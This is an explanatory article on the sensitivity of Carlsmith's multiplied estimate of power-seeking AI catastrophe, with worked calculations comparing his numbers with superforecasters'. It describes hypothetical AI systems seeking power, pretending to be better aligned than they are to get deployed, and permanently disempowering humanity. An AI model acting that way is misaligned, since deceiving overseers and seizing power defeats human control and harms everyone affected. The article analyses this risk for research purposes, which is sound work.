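# How single premises affect multiplied estimates of AI catastrophe risk: sensitivity on a log scale

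## The AI catastrophe argument as a chain of probabilities

Artificial intelligence (AI) has never caused a catastrophe for humanity, so nobody can calculate the risk of one from past cases. Some people estimate the risk directly, as a single overall judgement. Others list the steps that would have to happen first, such as the building of very capable systems and the loss of control over them, put a probability on each step, and multiply the probabilities. In the best-known calculation of this sort, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities in 2021 and got about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070.

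The argument is a chain of steps that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur. Each step has a step probability, and the product of these is the total probability of catastrophe. A step is called a "premise" when discussing the argument rather than the arithmetic.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

Suppose there is a 30% chance of heavy rain on Saturday, and the local football club calls off half its matches in heavy rain. Out of 100 such Saturdays, 30 would have heavy rain, and the club would call off the match on 15 of those. The chance of both is therefore 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. The 50% is a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened.

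The assumption greatly affects the result. Suppose the club also cancels two of the 70 dry matches because of illness, so that it cancels 17 matches in 100. Multiplying the 30% chance of rain by this overall 17% gives about 5%, a third of the correct 15%. The error arises because the 17% includes dry Saturdays, when the calculation should use the 50% cancellation rate for wet ones.

A longer chain works the same way, with each factor assuming everything that came before it:

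P = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n

Here P is the total probability, and p_i is the probability of step i given that all the earlier steps have happened. Because each p_i is conditional on the earlier steps, the rule holds even when the steps strongly influence one another, as they do in the AI case. If AI systems have already done enormous damage by seizing power, then several safeguards have failed, and the chance of something worse is much higher than it seemed before any of this happened.

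The numbers in such a chain are degrees of belief. A person who gives a step 40% is as confident in it as in drawing a red ball from an urn with 40 red balls and 60 black ones.

### Logarithms

Products are hard to compare by eye, and logarithms make it easier by turning them into sums. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number. The logarithm of 100 is 2, of 10 is 1, of 1 is 0, of 0.1 is −1 and of 0.01 is −2. Since multiplying powers of ten means adding their exponents, the logarithm of a product equals the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

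log P = log p_1 + log p_2 + ... + log p_n

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances. Going from 1% to 2% covers the same distance as going from 40% to 80%, about 0.30 in base 10, because both are doublings. On an ordinary scale, the second move is 40 times as long as the first. Adding distances on a logarithmic scale multiplies the corresponding numbers, which is how a slide rule works.

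No probability exceeds 1, so the logarithm of a step's probability is zero or negative. A certain step adds nothing to the sum, and each uncertain step lowers it by an amount that depends only on that step's probability. This amount has no upper limit, because the logarithm falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. Halving a probability always lowers its base-10 logarithm by about 0.30, whether it falls from 60% to 30% or from 0.002% to 0.001%.

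### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds research on AI risk. He worries about AI systems that seek power over people because power is useful for almost any objective, including objectives their makers never intended. He follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control.

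Carlsmith's argument concerns "APS systems" (advanced, planning and strategically aware), which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world accurately enough to predict how gaining power would affect those objectives. Each of Carlsmith's premises after the first is conditional on all the earlier ones.

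| Step | What must happen by 2070 | Step probability | Total so far | Logarithm of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | −0.187 |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | −0.097 |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | −0.398 |
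| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | −0.187 |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | −0.398 |
| Catastrophe | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | −0.022 |

The logarithms add up to −1.289, and 10 to the power −1.289 is 0.051, the same 5% that comes from multiplying.

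Carlsmith gives a reason for each number, but explains some much more fully than others. He bases the 65% for timelines on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on colleagues' investigations and expert opinion. He doesn't argue for it in the report and invites readers to substitute their own figure. He gives the incentives premise 80% because he expects planning and an understanding of the world to help with many of the tasks people want done. The remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised tools might do those tasks well enough without any one system being an agent in the relevant sense.

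Carlsmith spends the longest on alignment difficulty. He thinks it would be very hard to build a system that never seeks power under any circumstances, but the premise only concerns whether a system would seek power in the situations it meets once people are using it. Developers can influence those situations and limit what the system can do, so he finds this practical problem much harder to judge. The dangerous systems must also look attractive to deploy. A system could manage that by pretending to be better aligned than it is, but Carlsmith regards this as a fairly specific behaviour, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems in systems that aren't deceiving anyone. He also considers that overconfident decision-makers might deploy dangerous systems anyway, and that competitors might knowingly take the risk. He gives the premise a 40% probability.

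If the earlier premises hold, Carlsmith thinks high-impact failures become much more likely, because people are then probably building systems that are both dangerous and tempting. He leaves a 35% chance that such failures won't happen, since smaller accidents may prompt a response in time, the systems' abilities or time horizons may be limited, and everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. Damage of a trillion dollars, which he puts at about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far short of the end of human control, and he doesn't assume it would grow into the disempowerment of everyone. He gives that a 40% chance because a world that had reached that point would already be in a dire state. He admits he hasn't thought very much about the final premise, to which he gives 95%.

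He treated the result as tentative. With low-end and high-end figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit the six premises exactly. He also had doubts about the whole exercise, because detailed pictures of the future like this one generally turn out wrong and because the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it.

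Carlsmith raised his estimate of the total to above 10% in a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He had raised his numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment in particular, but had not settled on exact values. That May he added a note to the report giving the higher total, but left the old step probabilities unchanged. He then wrote a version less than half as long, which became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, Oxford University Press, 2025). Its conclusion, which he quoted when announcing it in 2023, again gives a total "greater than 10%" and describes the steps in words. He thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents will become feasible in his lifetime. He expects strong incentives to build them, and he finds it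 plausible that they will be hard to align, that people will deploy them anyway to catastrophic effect, and that efforts to contain the problem will fail.

So by Carlsmith's own account, the 2021 numbers are out of date. The timelines estimate is the most dated. Carlsmith published it nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and someone working through the chain today would probably give this first step a higher probability. His numbers are still worth studying because other people, including reviewers of the report and forecasters with strong track records, estimated the same steps, so readers can compare the results.

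### Why people split the argument

People can reach the same total while holding very different beliefs about the individual steps. Suppose Anna and Ben each multiply two probabilities and get 5%. Anna assigns 10% to dangerous systems being built and 50% to people losing control of them. Ben assigns 50% to the first step and 10% to the second. Good news about controlling AI should interest Ben less than it interests Anna, since he already expects control to succeed.

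Carlsmith had this use in mind. He gives "facilitating productive disagreement" as his reason for including numbers, and he told his 2022 audience that a detailed argument makes it easier to see which claims matter and where they might disagree with him. The report came out of a research programme at Open Philanthropy with the same purpose. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith recalls that an early goal was to let a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the organisation's staff follow their views on AI, and then either accept those views or point to where the staff had gone wrong.

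Critics dispute different premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the six premises short labels and sorts the objections by premise. Some critics object to the timelines, doubting that anyone can build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. Others question whether the worst kinds of disempowerment will happen. Still others reject the final premise on moral grounds, for instance because they think that improving the lives of people who would otherwise never exist does not make the world better, or because whatever replaces humanity might be wiser and more numerous. A philosopher in this last group could accept all of Carlsmith's forecasts about technology and politics and still reach a very low total, and no experiment on an AI system would change that philosopher's mind.

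Thorstad questions the support for alignment difficulty and for power-seeking, the latter of which corresponds to Carlsmith's high-impact failures. Both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power serves so many different goals that agents with very different goals will tend to seek it. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the stronger claim that the agent would pursue power. Agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it. The argument for catastrophe depends on the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad examines leading informal and formal defences of that claim and finds that they do not establish it.

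A reader convinced by Thorstad should lower the probability that alignment is difficult, and perhaps the probability of high-impact failures, but can leave the timeline estimate unchanged. It is less clear how far to lower the probability of high-impact failures, because that estimate assumes alignment has proved difficult, which concedes part of what Thorstad disputes. Thorstad sets such conditions aside and treats the premises as independent claims, which suits a philosophical critique, but the conditions must be restored before the probabilities are multiplied.

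Splitting the argument into premises can also show where a small disagreement comes from. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, filled in the chain for the Alignment Newsletter without looking at Carlsmith's numbers, and got 3%. He then decided that he had set the figure for high-impact failures too low and moved to about 4%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. He attributed the remaining gap mainly to his greater optimism about possible remedies, and added that such differences were tiny beside the overall uncertainty. The difference is indeed small, but he could identify its main source, which he could not have done from the two totals alone.

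*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, breaks much the same argument into five claims instead of six. Some critics complain that long chains push the total estimate down. People still split the argument into premises because they disagree so widely about the risk. Carlsmith said in a 2022 talk that some of the people who had looked at his argument put the chance of doom by 2070 at 70% or 80%, while others put it very low.

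It is hard to tell from the totals alone which steps account for gaps of that size, or even for a much smaller one, Carlsmith's own move from 5% to above 10%. Raising the probability of each of the four steps he mentioned by a fifth of its value would take the total to 10.7%. Doubling alignment difficulty alone, from 40% to 80%, would take it to 10.3%. The first change is a slightly more pessimistic view of four premises and the second is a reversal on one, but they produce almost the same total.

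## What changing one step does to the total

Both of those changes to Carlsmith's chain roughly double the total. Raising four steps by a fifth multiplies it by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, and doubling alignment difficulty multiplies it by 2. As in any chain of multiplied probabilities, neither factor depends on the starting values of the steps.

### Every step has an elasticity of 1

Natural logarithms, written ln, give the shortest proof. They work like base-10 logarithms but have a base of about 2.718, which makes a small change in the logarithm almost equal to the percentage change in the number itself. Raising a number by 1%, for example, adds 0.00995 to its natural logarithm. The logarithm of the total is again the sum of the logarithms of the steps:

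ln P = ln p_1 + ln p_2 + ... + ln p_n

Multiplying one step by a factor k, with the others unchanged, changes its term in the sum from ln p_i to ln p_i + ln k. The sum therefore changes by ln k, and the total becomes k × P.

Halving the probability of any step halves the total, whether that probability was 90% or 2%. In a chain of just those two steps, the total is 1.8%. Cutting the first step by 45 percentage points, from 90% to 45%, lowers the total to 0.9%, and so does cutting the second by one point, from 2% to 1%.

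Economists call the percentage change in one quantity per one percent change in another an elasticity. In the notation of calculus, the elasticity of the total with respect to step i is

(∂P/∂p_i) × (p_i/P) = (P/p_i) × (p_i/P) = 1

The total is proportional to each step, so multiplying one step by any factor multiplies the total by the same factor, as long as the step stays at or below 100%. Most other elasticities hold only for small changes, because the relationship between the two quantities is curved.

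When several steps change together, their factors multiply. Cutting each of Carlsmith's six steps by 10% leaves 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%, of the original total. The total therefore falls by 47%, less than the 60% obtained by adding the six cuts.

The rule also assumes that the other steps stay fixed, but new evidence often changes more than one. Someone who comes to think that alignment is harder might raise that step from 40% to 50%, and then decide that high-impact failures are also more likely, raising that step from 65% to 78%. The first revision multiplies the total by 1.25 and the second by 1.2, so the new total is 1.5 times the old one, or 7.7%. Attributing the whole increase to the alignment step would overstate its effect.

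### Percentage points give a different answer

People usually discuss probabilities in percentage points, and a one-point change moves the total more in some steps than in others. The slope of a step is how many points the total P moves for each point of change in the step's probability p_i. It equals P/p_i, the product of all the other steps' probabilities. Since P is the same for every step, the slope is steepest where p_i is lowest.

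Changing one premise changes the total by the same proportion, so a ten-point cut matters more when the premise starts lower. Lowering the disempowerment premise in Carlsmith's chain from 40% to 30% cuts it by a quarter, so the total also falls by a quarter, from 5.14% to 3.85%, a drop of 1.28 points. Lowering the final premise from 95% to 85% cuts it by only about a tenth, and the total drops by 0.54 points.

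A step's slope depends on the probabilities of the other steps. If the probability for timelines rose from 65% to 100%, the slope of every other step would rise by more than half. The ten-point cut to disempowerment would then take 1.98 points off the total, though the elasticity of disempowerment would still be 1.

### What happens if a step becomes certain

Removing all doubt about a step means raising p_i to 100%, which multiplies the total by 1/p_i, the maximum increase factor. This factor is 2.5 for alignment difficulty and for disempowerment, which are each at 40%. It is 1.05 for the final premise, which is already close to 100%.

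The table gives all three measures for Carlsmith's chain, starting from his total of 5.1%.

| Step | Step probability | Total if the step halves | Fall in total from a ten-point cut | Maximum increase factor | Total if the step is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 2.6% | 0.79 points | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 2.6% | 0.64 points | 1.25 | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 2.6% | 1.28 points | 2.50 | 12.8% |
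| High-impact failures | 65% | 2.6% | 0.79 points | 1.54 | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 2.6% | 1.28 points | 2.50 | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 2.6% | 0.54 points | 1.05 | 5.4% |

The fourth and sixth columns contain the same digits because the total is zero when a step is impossible and rises in a straight line as the step becomes more likely. The slope of that line therefore determines the total when the step is certain. Slope and maximum increase factor always rank the steps in the same order. They are still worth keeping separate because the slope is in percentage points and depends on the probabilities of the other steps, while the factor is a ratio that depends only on the probability of the step itself.

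The six factors multiply to about 19.5, which is 1/P, because making every step certain would raise the total from 5.1% to 100%.

A revised view of AI progress can raise the total only a little by itself. Replacing the 65% for timelines with 100% would bring it to 7.9%, and making incentives certain as well would bring it to 9.9%. To get from this chain to Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10%, a reader would have to raise at least one of the last four numbers, however fast AI advances.

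### Lowering the total is easier than raising it

Raising a step's probability p_i can multiply the total by at most 1/p_i, but lowering it can divide the total by any factor. In Carlsmith's estimate, raising the final premise from 95% to 100% adds about 0.3 percentage points to the total. Cutting it to 9.5% divides the total by 10, and cutting it to 0.95% divides it by 100. A premise near 100% therefore still matters, because lowering it can reduce the total as much as lowering any other premise by the same factor.

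Carlsmith considers why somebody might lower the probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Sufficiently intelligent systems might all converge on similar objectives, and those objectives might be good. He doubts that systems would converge on a goal because it is "intrinsically right", but finds other reasons for convergence, such as the benefits of cooperation, harder to judge. The systems that replaced human control might also be conscious and lead happy lives. A reader who agreed with Carlsmith about every earlier step but put this probability at 50% would get a total of 2.7%. Lowering it to 5% would give a total of 0.27%.

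The total also can't be higher than the lowest step. Two of Carlsmith's six steps are at 40%, so his total can't exceed 16%, even if the other four were all 100%.

People who think the risk is much lower than Carlsmith does can therefore have a simpler disagreement with him than people who think it is much higher. A critic can lower his total to 0.5% by dividing any one of the six steps by ten. Raising the total to 50% requires multiplying it by 9.7. Setting both of the 40% steps to 100% gives 32%, and setting the timelines step to 100% as well gives 49.4%. Somebody who accepts Carlsmith's six steps and arrives at 50% must therefore have raised at least four of his numbers.

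### Equal elasticity does not make the steps equally important

An elasticity of 1 means that changing a step by some percentage changes the total by the same percentage. It doesn't measure how large a change is plausible, so two steps with the same elasticity can contribute very different amounts of uncertainty to the total.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks further evidence could put incentives anywhere from 60% to 95%, and alignment difficulty anywhere from 10% to 80%. Moving incentives from the bottom to the top of its range raises Carlsmith's total from 3.9% to 6.1%, while doing the same for alignment difficulty raises it from 1.3% to 10.3%. Alignment difficulty changes the total more because the top of its range is eight times the bottom, compared with about 1.6 times for incentives. For this reader, research on alignment difficulty could therefore change the total far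 more than research on incentives, although a 1% relative change in either step has the same effect.

A plausible range for each number has to come from the reasons behind it. For disempowerment, Carlsmith gives reasons for both a lower and a higher number. Serious accidents might lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans, much as nuclear accidents contributed to cutbacks in nuclear power in countries such as the United States. But if AI systems increasingly automate their own development, their abilities could grow so quickly that people have little time to learn from early failures. Competition could also penalise cautious developers if safe systems cost more or do less. A reader could reasonably give any of these points more weight than Carlsmith does. Halving his 40% estimate would lower the total to 2.6%, and doubling it would raise the total to 10.3%.

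The final premise, at 95%, can't rise much, but it may have a long way to fall. Lowering it to 50% cuts the total by 47%, nearly as much as halving the disempowerment premise. Carlsmith gave the final premise little thought, so his 95% is weak evidence of where other careful people would put it. A premise's distance from 100% limits how far it can rise, but we have to ask people for their estimates to learn how much they differ.

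### The same measures in reliability engineering

Engineers have compared the parts of a system in these ways for decades, using what they call importance measures, to decide, for example, which parts of a nuclear power station need the most attention. A chain of necessary steps corresponds to a system that fails only when every component fails. For example, a hospital with mains electricity, a generator and a battery loses power only if all three fail. Each of those failures corresponds to a step in the chain, and the blackout corresponds to the catastrophe.

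The slope is the oldest of these measures. Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, credits it to Birnbaum, who in 1969 defined a component's importance as the rate at which the system's reliability improves as the component becomes more reliable. It equals the probability of system failure when the component has failed minus the probability when the component works. In the hospital the second probability is zero, so the slope is the product of the other components' failure probabilities, which is P/p_i.

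Lambert gives the example of a system that fails only if both of its components fail, where one component's failure rate is a hundred times the other's. When the weaker component has a 50% chance of having failed, the sturdier one has a chance of about 0.7%. Raising the sturdier component's failure probability by one percentage point then adds half a point to the risk of system failure, while raising the weaker component's by one point adds only 0.007 points. Birnbaum's measure therefore ranks the sturdier component as more important, just as a one-point change to the least likely step of a chain changes the total most.

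Birnbaum's measure is also the sum of the gain from making a component certain to work and the loss from making it certain to fail, as *A measure of the importance of roads based on topography and traffic* (2021) sets out. In a chain, the first is the fall in the total when a step becomes impossible, and the second is the rise when it becomes certain. For disempowerment, the fall is 5.1 points and the rise is 7.7. For the final premise, the fall is again 5.1 points, because ruling out any step removes the entire total, but the rise is only 0.3.

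Borgonovo (2006), in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, reports the common criticism that Birnbaum's measure of a component's importance doesn't depend on the component's own probability of failing. Criticality importance corrects this by multiplying the slope by p_i/P. Borgonovo notes that economists call the result elasticity. Contini and Matuzas (2010), in *Components' Importance Measures for Initiating and Enabling Events in Fault Tree Analysis*, also define criticality importance as the relative change in the system's failure probability for a relative change in the component's.

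Lambert arrives at criticality importance another way. He asks how likely it is, given that the system has failed, that a particular component has failed and that the system would work if that component did. During a blackout at the hospital, all three supplies are out and restoring any one of them would bring the power back, so the probability is 1 for each supply. It is also 1 for both components in Lambert's two-component system, even though their failure rates differ by a factor of 100.

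Engineers call the maximum increase factor risk achievement worth. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends it for deciding which features of a plant most need to be kept reliable, and recommends risk reduction worth for choosing the improvements that would reduce risk the most. Contini and Matuzas define risk achievement worth as the risk with the component failed divided by the present risk, and risk reduction worth as the present risk divided by the risk with the component working perfectly. By their formulas, risk achievement worth cannot exceed one divided by the present risk, while risk reduction worth has no upper limit.

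Blocking any step in a chain prevents the catastrophe, so risk reduction worth is infinite for every step and cannot rank them. Risk achievement worth can, because it measures how much the total rises if a step becomes certain. In Carlsmith's chain, it is highest for alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Each has a 40% probability, so making either one certain would multiply the total by 2.5.

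Regulators favour two measures that behave in much the same way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* lists risk achievement worth and the Fussell-Vesely measure as the common choices at the agency. The Fussell-Vesely measure is the share of the risk from combinations of failures that include a given component. A chain has only one combination, which includes every step, so the measure is 1 for every step.

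| Engineering measure | Value for step i of a chain | Which steps rank highest |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | P/p_i | The least likely |
| Criticality importance | 1 | All equal |
| Fussell-Vesely | 1 | All equal |
| Risk achievement worth | 1/p_i | The least likely |
| Risk reduction worth | Infinite | All equal |

*A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making* (Borgonovo and Apostolakis, 2001) introduced the differential importance measure, which makes the choice between slope and elasticity explicit. It divides a small change in overall risk among the components that caused it. The user must first decide how the components' probabilities change. The ranking is the same as Birnbaum's if they all change by the same number of percentage points, and the same as criticality importance if they all change by the same percentage of their own values.

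Lowering every step in Carlsmith's chain by 0.1 percentage points lowers the total by about 0.053 points. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment, the two steps set at 40%, each account for 24% of the fall, timelines and high-impact failures for 15% each, incentives for 12% and the final premise for 10%. Lowering every step by 1% of its value lowers the total by about 6%, and each step accounts for exactly a sixth of that fall. The shares can be added together, a property that Borgonovo and Apostolakis emphasise, so the two 40% steps together account for 48% of the first fall and 33% of the second.

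Engineers separate measures of small changes from measures of drastic ones. Borgonovo and Smith (2012), in *Importance measures with finite changes*, put the Birnbaum, criticality and differential measures in the first group and risk achievement worth in the second. The distinction matters less when only one step of a chain changes, because the total is a straight-line function of that step, so the slope predicts the effect of a large change as accurately as a small one. It matters again when several steps change together, as with the six cuts of 10%.

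Lambert assumes that components fail independently, but the steps towards an AI catastrophe are not independent. Borgonovo warns that when failures depend on one another, setting one probability to 100% differs from learning that the component has failed. A flood might knock out both the hospital's generator and its battery, so learning that the generator has failed should also raise the estimated probability that the battery has failed. He notes that most standard software sets the one probability to 100% and leaves the others unchanged.

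The maximum increase factor measures how much the total rises when one premise is set to 100% and the others stay fixed. This calculation is valid for a chain of conditional probabilities, but its meaning is narrow. Setting Carlsmith's disempowerment premise to 100% raises his total from 5.1% to 12.8%. Here we are certain only that misaligned systems will go on to disempower humanity if they cause a trillion dollars of damage. Learning that AI systems had actually disempowered humanity in this way would also confirm the first four premises. Only the final premise would remain in doubt, so the probability of catastrophe would be 95%.

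## Dividing a disagreement between two forecasters among the steps

The slope, the elasticity and the maximum increase factor are all calculated from one person's estimates. To explain why two people reach different totals, we need the ratio between their estimates at each step.

### Log ratios and log shares

Call the two forecasters A and B, and write p_iA and p_iB for their probabilities of step i. Dividing A's total by B's and taking logarithms gives

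ln(P_A/P_B) = ln(p_1A/p_1B) + ln(p_2A/p_2B) + ... + ln(p_nA/p_nB)

Each term on the right is the log ratio of one step. The terms add up exactly to the log ratio of the totals, however far apart the two forecasters' estimates are. A step's log share is its log ratio divided by the log ratio of the totals, so the log shares add up to 100%. The shares are the same in base 10 and natural logarithms because the base cancels.

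Suppose Clara gives the two steps of a chain probabilities of 80% and 50%, while David gives them 40% and 10%. Clara's total is 40% and David's is 4%. They differ by 40 percentage points on both steps, but Clara's estimate is twice David's on the first and five times his on the second. On a log scale, the first step therefore accounts for ln 2/ln 10, or about 30%, of the gap between their totals, and the second accounts for ln 5/ln 10, or about 70%. If David adopted Clara's number for the second step, the tenfold gap would shrink to a twofold one.

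A step's log share is negative when the forecaster with the higher total has the lower estimate for that step. The remaining shares then add up to more than 100%, and a single step's share can exceed 100%.

Log shares stop being useful when the totals nearly coincide. Anna estimated 10% and 50% for the two steps and Ben estimated 50% and 10%, so both reached 5%. Their log shares are undefined because calculating them would require dividing by the log ratio of the totals, which is zero. If Ben raised his second estimate from 10% to 12%, his total would be 6%, and the two steps would have log shares of 883% and −783%. In such cases, it is clearer to give the ratios themselves. Ben's estimate is five times Anna's on the first step, and Anna's is about four times Ben's on the second.

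### How much one step can explain

If the lower of two forecasters' estimates for a step is q, that step explains at most a factor of 1/q in the ratio of their totals, because the lower estimate can't rise above 1.

If two forecasters both put a step at 80% or more, that step explains at most a factor of 1.25 of the difference between their totals, reached when one says 80% and the other 100%. When the totals differ by a factor of 25, this is at most about 7% of the difference on a log scale. Three such steps together explain at most a factor of 1.95. If the lower of the two estimates for a step is 10%, the step can explain up to a factor of 10, and if it is 1%, up to a factor of 100.

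A step can contribute less to the disagreement than the bound allows. If two forecasters both give a step 1%, the ratio of their estimates is 1, so the step adds nothing to the gap between their totals, even though it helps make both totals low.

A premise that one forecaster considers almost certain can add a lot to a disagreement if the other doubts it. If one puts the premise at 99% and the other at 3%, it contributes a factor of 33 to the ratio between their final estimates. The forecaster at 99% may never have thought of the premise as open to dispute.

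Two forecasters' totals can also differ widely when both consider every step more likely than not. Suppose one gives each step of a six-step chain 95% and the other gives each step 56%. Their totals are 73.5% and 3.1%, which differ by a factor of 24. Each step contributes a factor of only 1.7, or one sixth of the gap on a log scale.

When two forecasters each multiply n steps, the log ratios of their estimates for the steps add up to the log ratio of their totals. At least one step's log ratio must therefore be as large as the average, which means the two estimates for that step differ by at least the nth root of the ratio of the totals. With six steps and a tenfold gap between the totals, that is a factor of 1.47. The higher estimate can't exceed 100%, so the lower one must be 68% or less. With a thousandfold gap, the factor is 3.16 and the lower estimate must be 32% or less.

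A single step can explain a large factor between two forecasters' estimates only if one forecaster gives it a low probability and the other gives it a much higher one. The least likely steps therefore do not always contribute most to the disagreement.

### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

Good Judgment is a forecasting company that works with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the company's superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions on his questions.

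Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, each gave their first answers alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their numbers, and where others added forecasts. It reopened the questions for a last round of updates in May 2023. The final figure for each question is the median of everyone's most recent forecast.

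Good Judgment took a separate median for each question, so the six numbers may not match any one person's views. The product of the six medians is 0.21%, lower than the superforecasters' direct estimate of 1%. The table divides the gap between the two products as though the medians came from a single forecaster.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Difference in points | Ratio | Log ratio | Log share |
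|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | −15 | 0.81 | −0.208 | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | −10 | 0.89 | −0.118 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | −18 | 0.69 | −0.372 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | +40 | 2.60 | 0.956 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | +35 | 8.00 | 2.079 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | +55 | 2.38 | 0.865 | 27% |
| Total | 5.14% | 0.21% | +4.93 | 24.6 | 3.203 | 100% |

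Carlsmith's final estimate is almost 25 times the superforecasters', but they gave higher probabilities to each of the first three steps: that dangerous systems become feasible, that there are strong incentives to build them, and that alignment proves difficult. Their first three probabilities multiply to 41.8%, twice Carlsmith's 20.8%. If they had agreed with him on those steps, his final estimate would have been 49 times theirs.

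The order reverses at the high-impact failures step, after which Carlsmith's running total is 13.5% and the superforecasters' is 10.4%. The two forecasts therefore give similar chances that AI systems seeking power will do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070. They differ mostly over what would follow, with the last two steps, disempowerment and catastrophe, accounting for 92% of the gap on a log scale.

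Disempowerment has by far the largest log share of the disagreement because the superforecasters' estimate for it is so low. At 5%, the step could have explained a factor of up to 20, but it explains a factor of 8 because Carlsmith's estimate is only 40%. If the disagreements were ranked by percentage points, disempowerment would come third and the final premise would come first, with estimates 55 points apart. The final premise explains a factor of only 2.4, close to the maximum of 2.5 when the lower estimate is 40%.

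Carlsmith regards the final premise, unlike the others, as largely a matter of ethics, so he was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. If the superforecasters adopted his 95%, their total would rise to 0.50%, but his would still be about ten times as high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what will happen rather than whether it would be a catastrophe.

The superforecasters' answers changed a good deal between the two dates. Disempowerment's large log share looks fairly robust to this change, but the final premise's share depends on which round of answers one uses. In September 2022, the medians for the six steps in order were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.89%, about a sixth of Carlsmith's total. Disempowerment already had a log share of 62%, close to its later 65%. The final premise's share was only 12%, and it more than doubled when the median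 for that premise dropped to 40%.

### Swapping one estimate at a time

Another way to look for the source of a disagreement is to replace one person's estimate for one step with the other's and recalculate the total. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues made an online tool that does this during AI Safety Camp 2026, a research programme, and describe it in *We made a map of the doom debate*.

Their map is a tree rather than a single chain. It first separates worlds where AI makes a catastrophe more likely from worlds where it doesn't. It then divides the first group by whether most of the danger comes from one AI system or several, and continues branching. Users set the probability of each branch and of a catastrophe within it, and the website calculates the overall probability.

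One of the tool's two kinds of analysis, sensitivity analysis, takes the derivative of the overall probability with respect to each number, which in a chain is the slope. Herrington and colleagues suggest using it to see where changing your mind would matter most. But it uses only one person's numbers, so it can't show which steps account for a disagreement between two forecasters. For example, alignment difficulty and disempowerment have the same slope in Carlsmith's chain, but their log shares of his disagreement with the superforecasters are −12% and 65%.

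The crux analysis compares the numbers of two forecasters, A and B, using two bars for each point in the tree. One bar shows how far A's overall probability would move towards B's if A adopted B's number there, and the other shows how far B's would move towards A's if B adopted A's number. In one example, A puts the chance of catastrophe from multiple AI systems at 10% and B puts it at 15%. Adopting B's number would raise A's overall probability by 2.2 points, and adopting A's would lower B's by 2.4 points.

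The two bars are nearly equal there because A and B give similar probabilities of ending up in a world of that kind. A five-point change moves the total by 2.2 points in one case and 2.4 in the other, so the slopes are 0.44 and 0.48. The two bars can differ far more when the forecasters disagree widely about the other steps.

| Step to swap | Carlsmith's total with the superforecasters' number | Superforecasters' total with Carlsmith's number |
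|---|---|---|
| None | 5.14% | 0.21% |
| Timelines | 6.32% | 0.17% |
| Incentives | 5.78% | 0.19% |
| Alignment difficulty | 7.45% | 0.14% |
| High-impact failures | 1.98% | 0.54% |
| Disempowerment | 0.64% | 1.67% |
| Catastrophe | 2.16% | 0.50% |

Adopting the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment cuts Carlsmith's total from 5.14% to 0.64%, a fall of 4.50 points. Adopting Carlsmith's 40% raises the superforecasters' total from 0.21% to 1.67%, a rise of 1.46 points. Both substitutions change the same step by 35 points, but the effect is three times as large for Carlsmith because his other five steps multiply to 12.8%, compared with 4.2% for the superforecasters. As a ratio, the effect is the same size in both cases, because each total changes by a factor of eight.

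Some of the swaps widen the gap. If Carlsmith adopted the superforecasters' probability that alignment is difficult, his total would rise to 7.45%, further from theirs. Herrington and colleagues draw the bar for such a swap in the opposite direction, and give the example of someone who is more pessimistic than their opponent on every point but one. The steps that widen the gap also have negative log shares.

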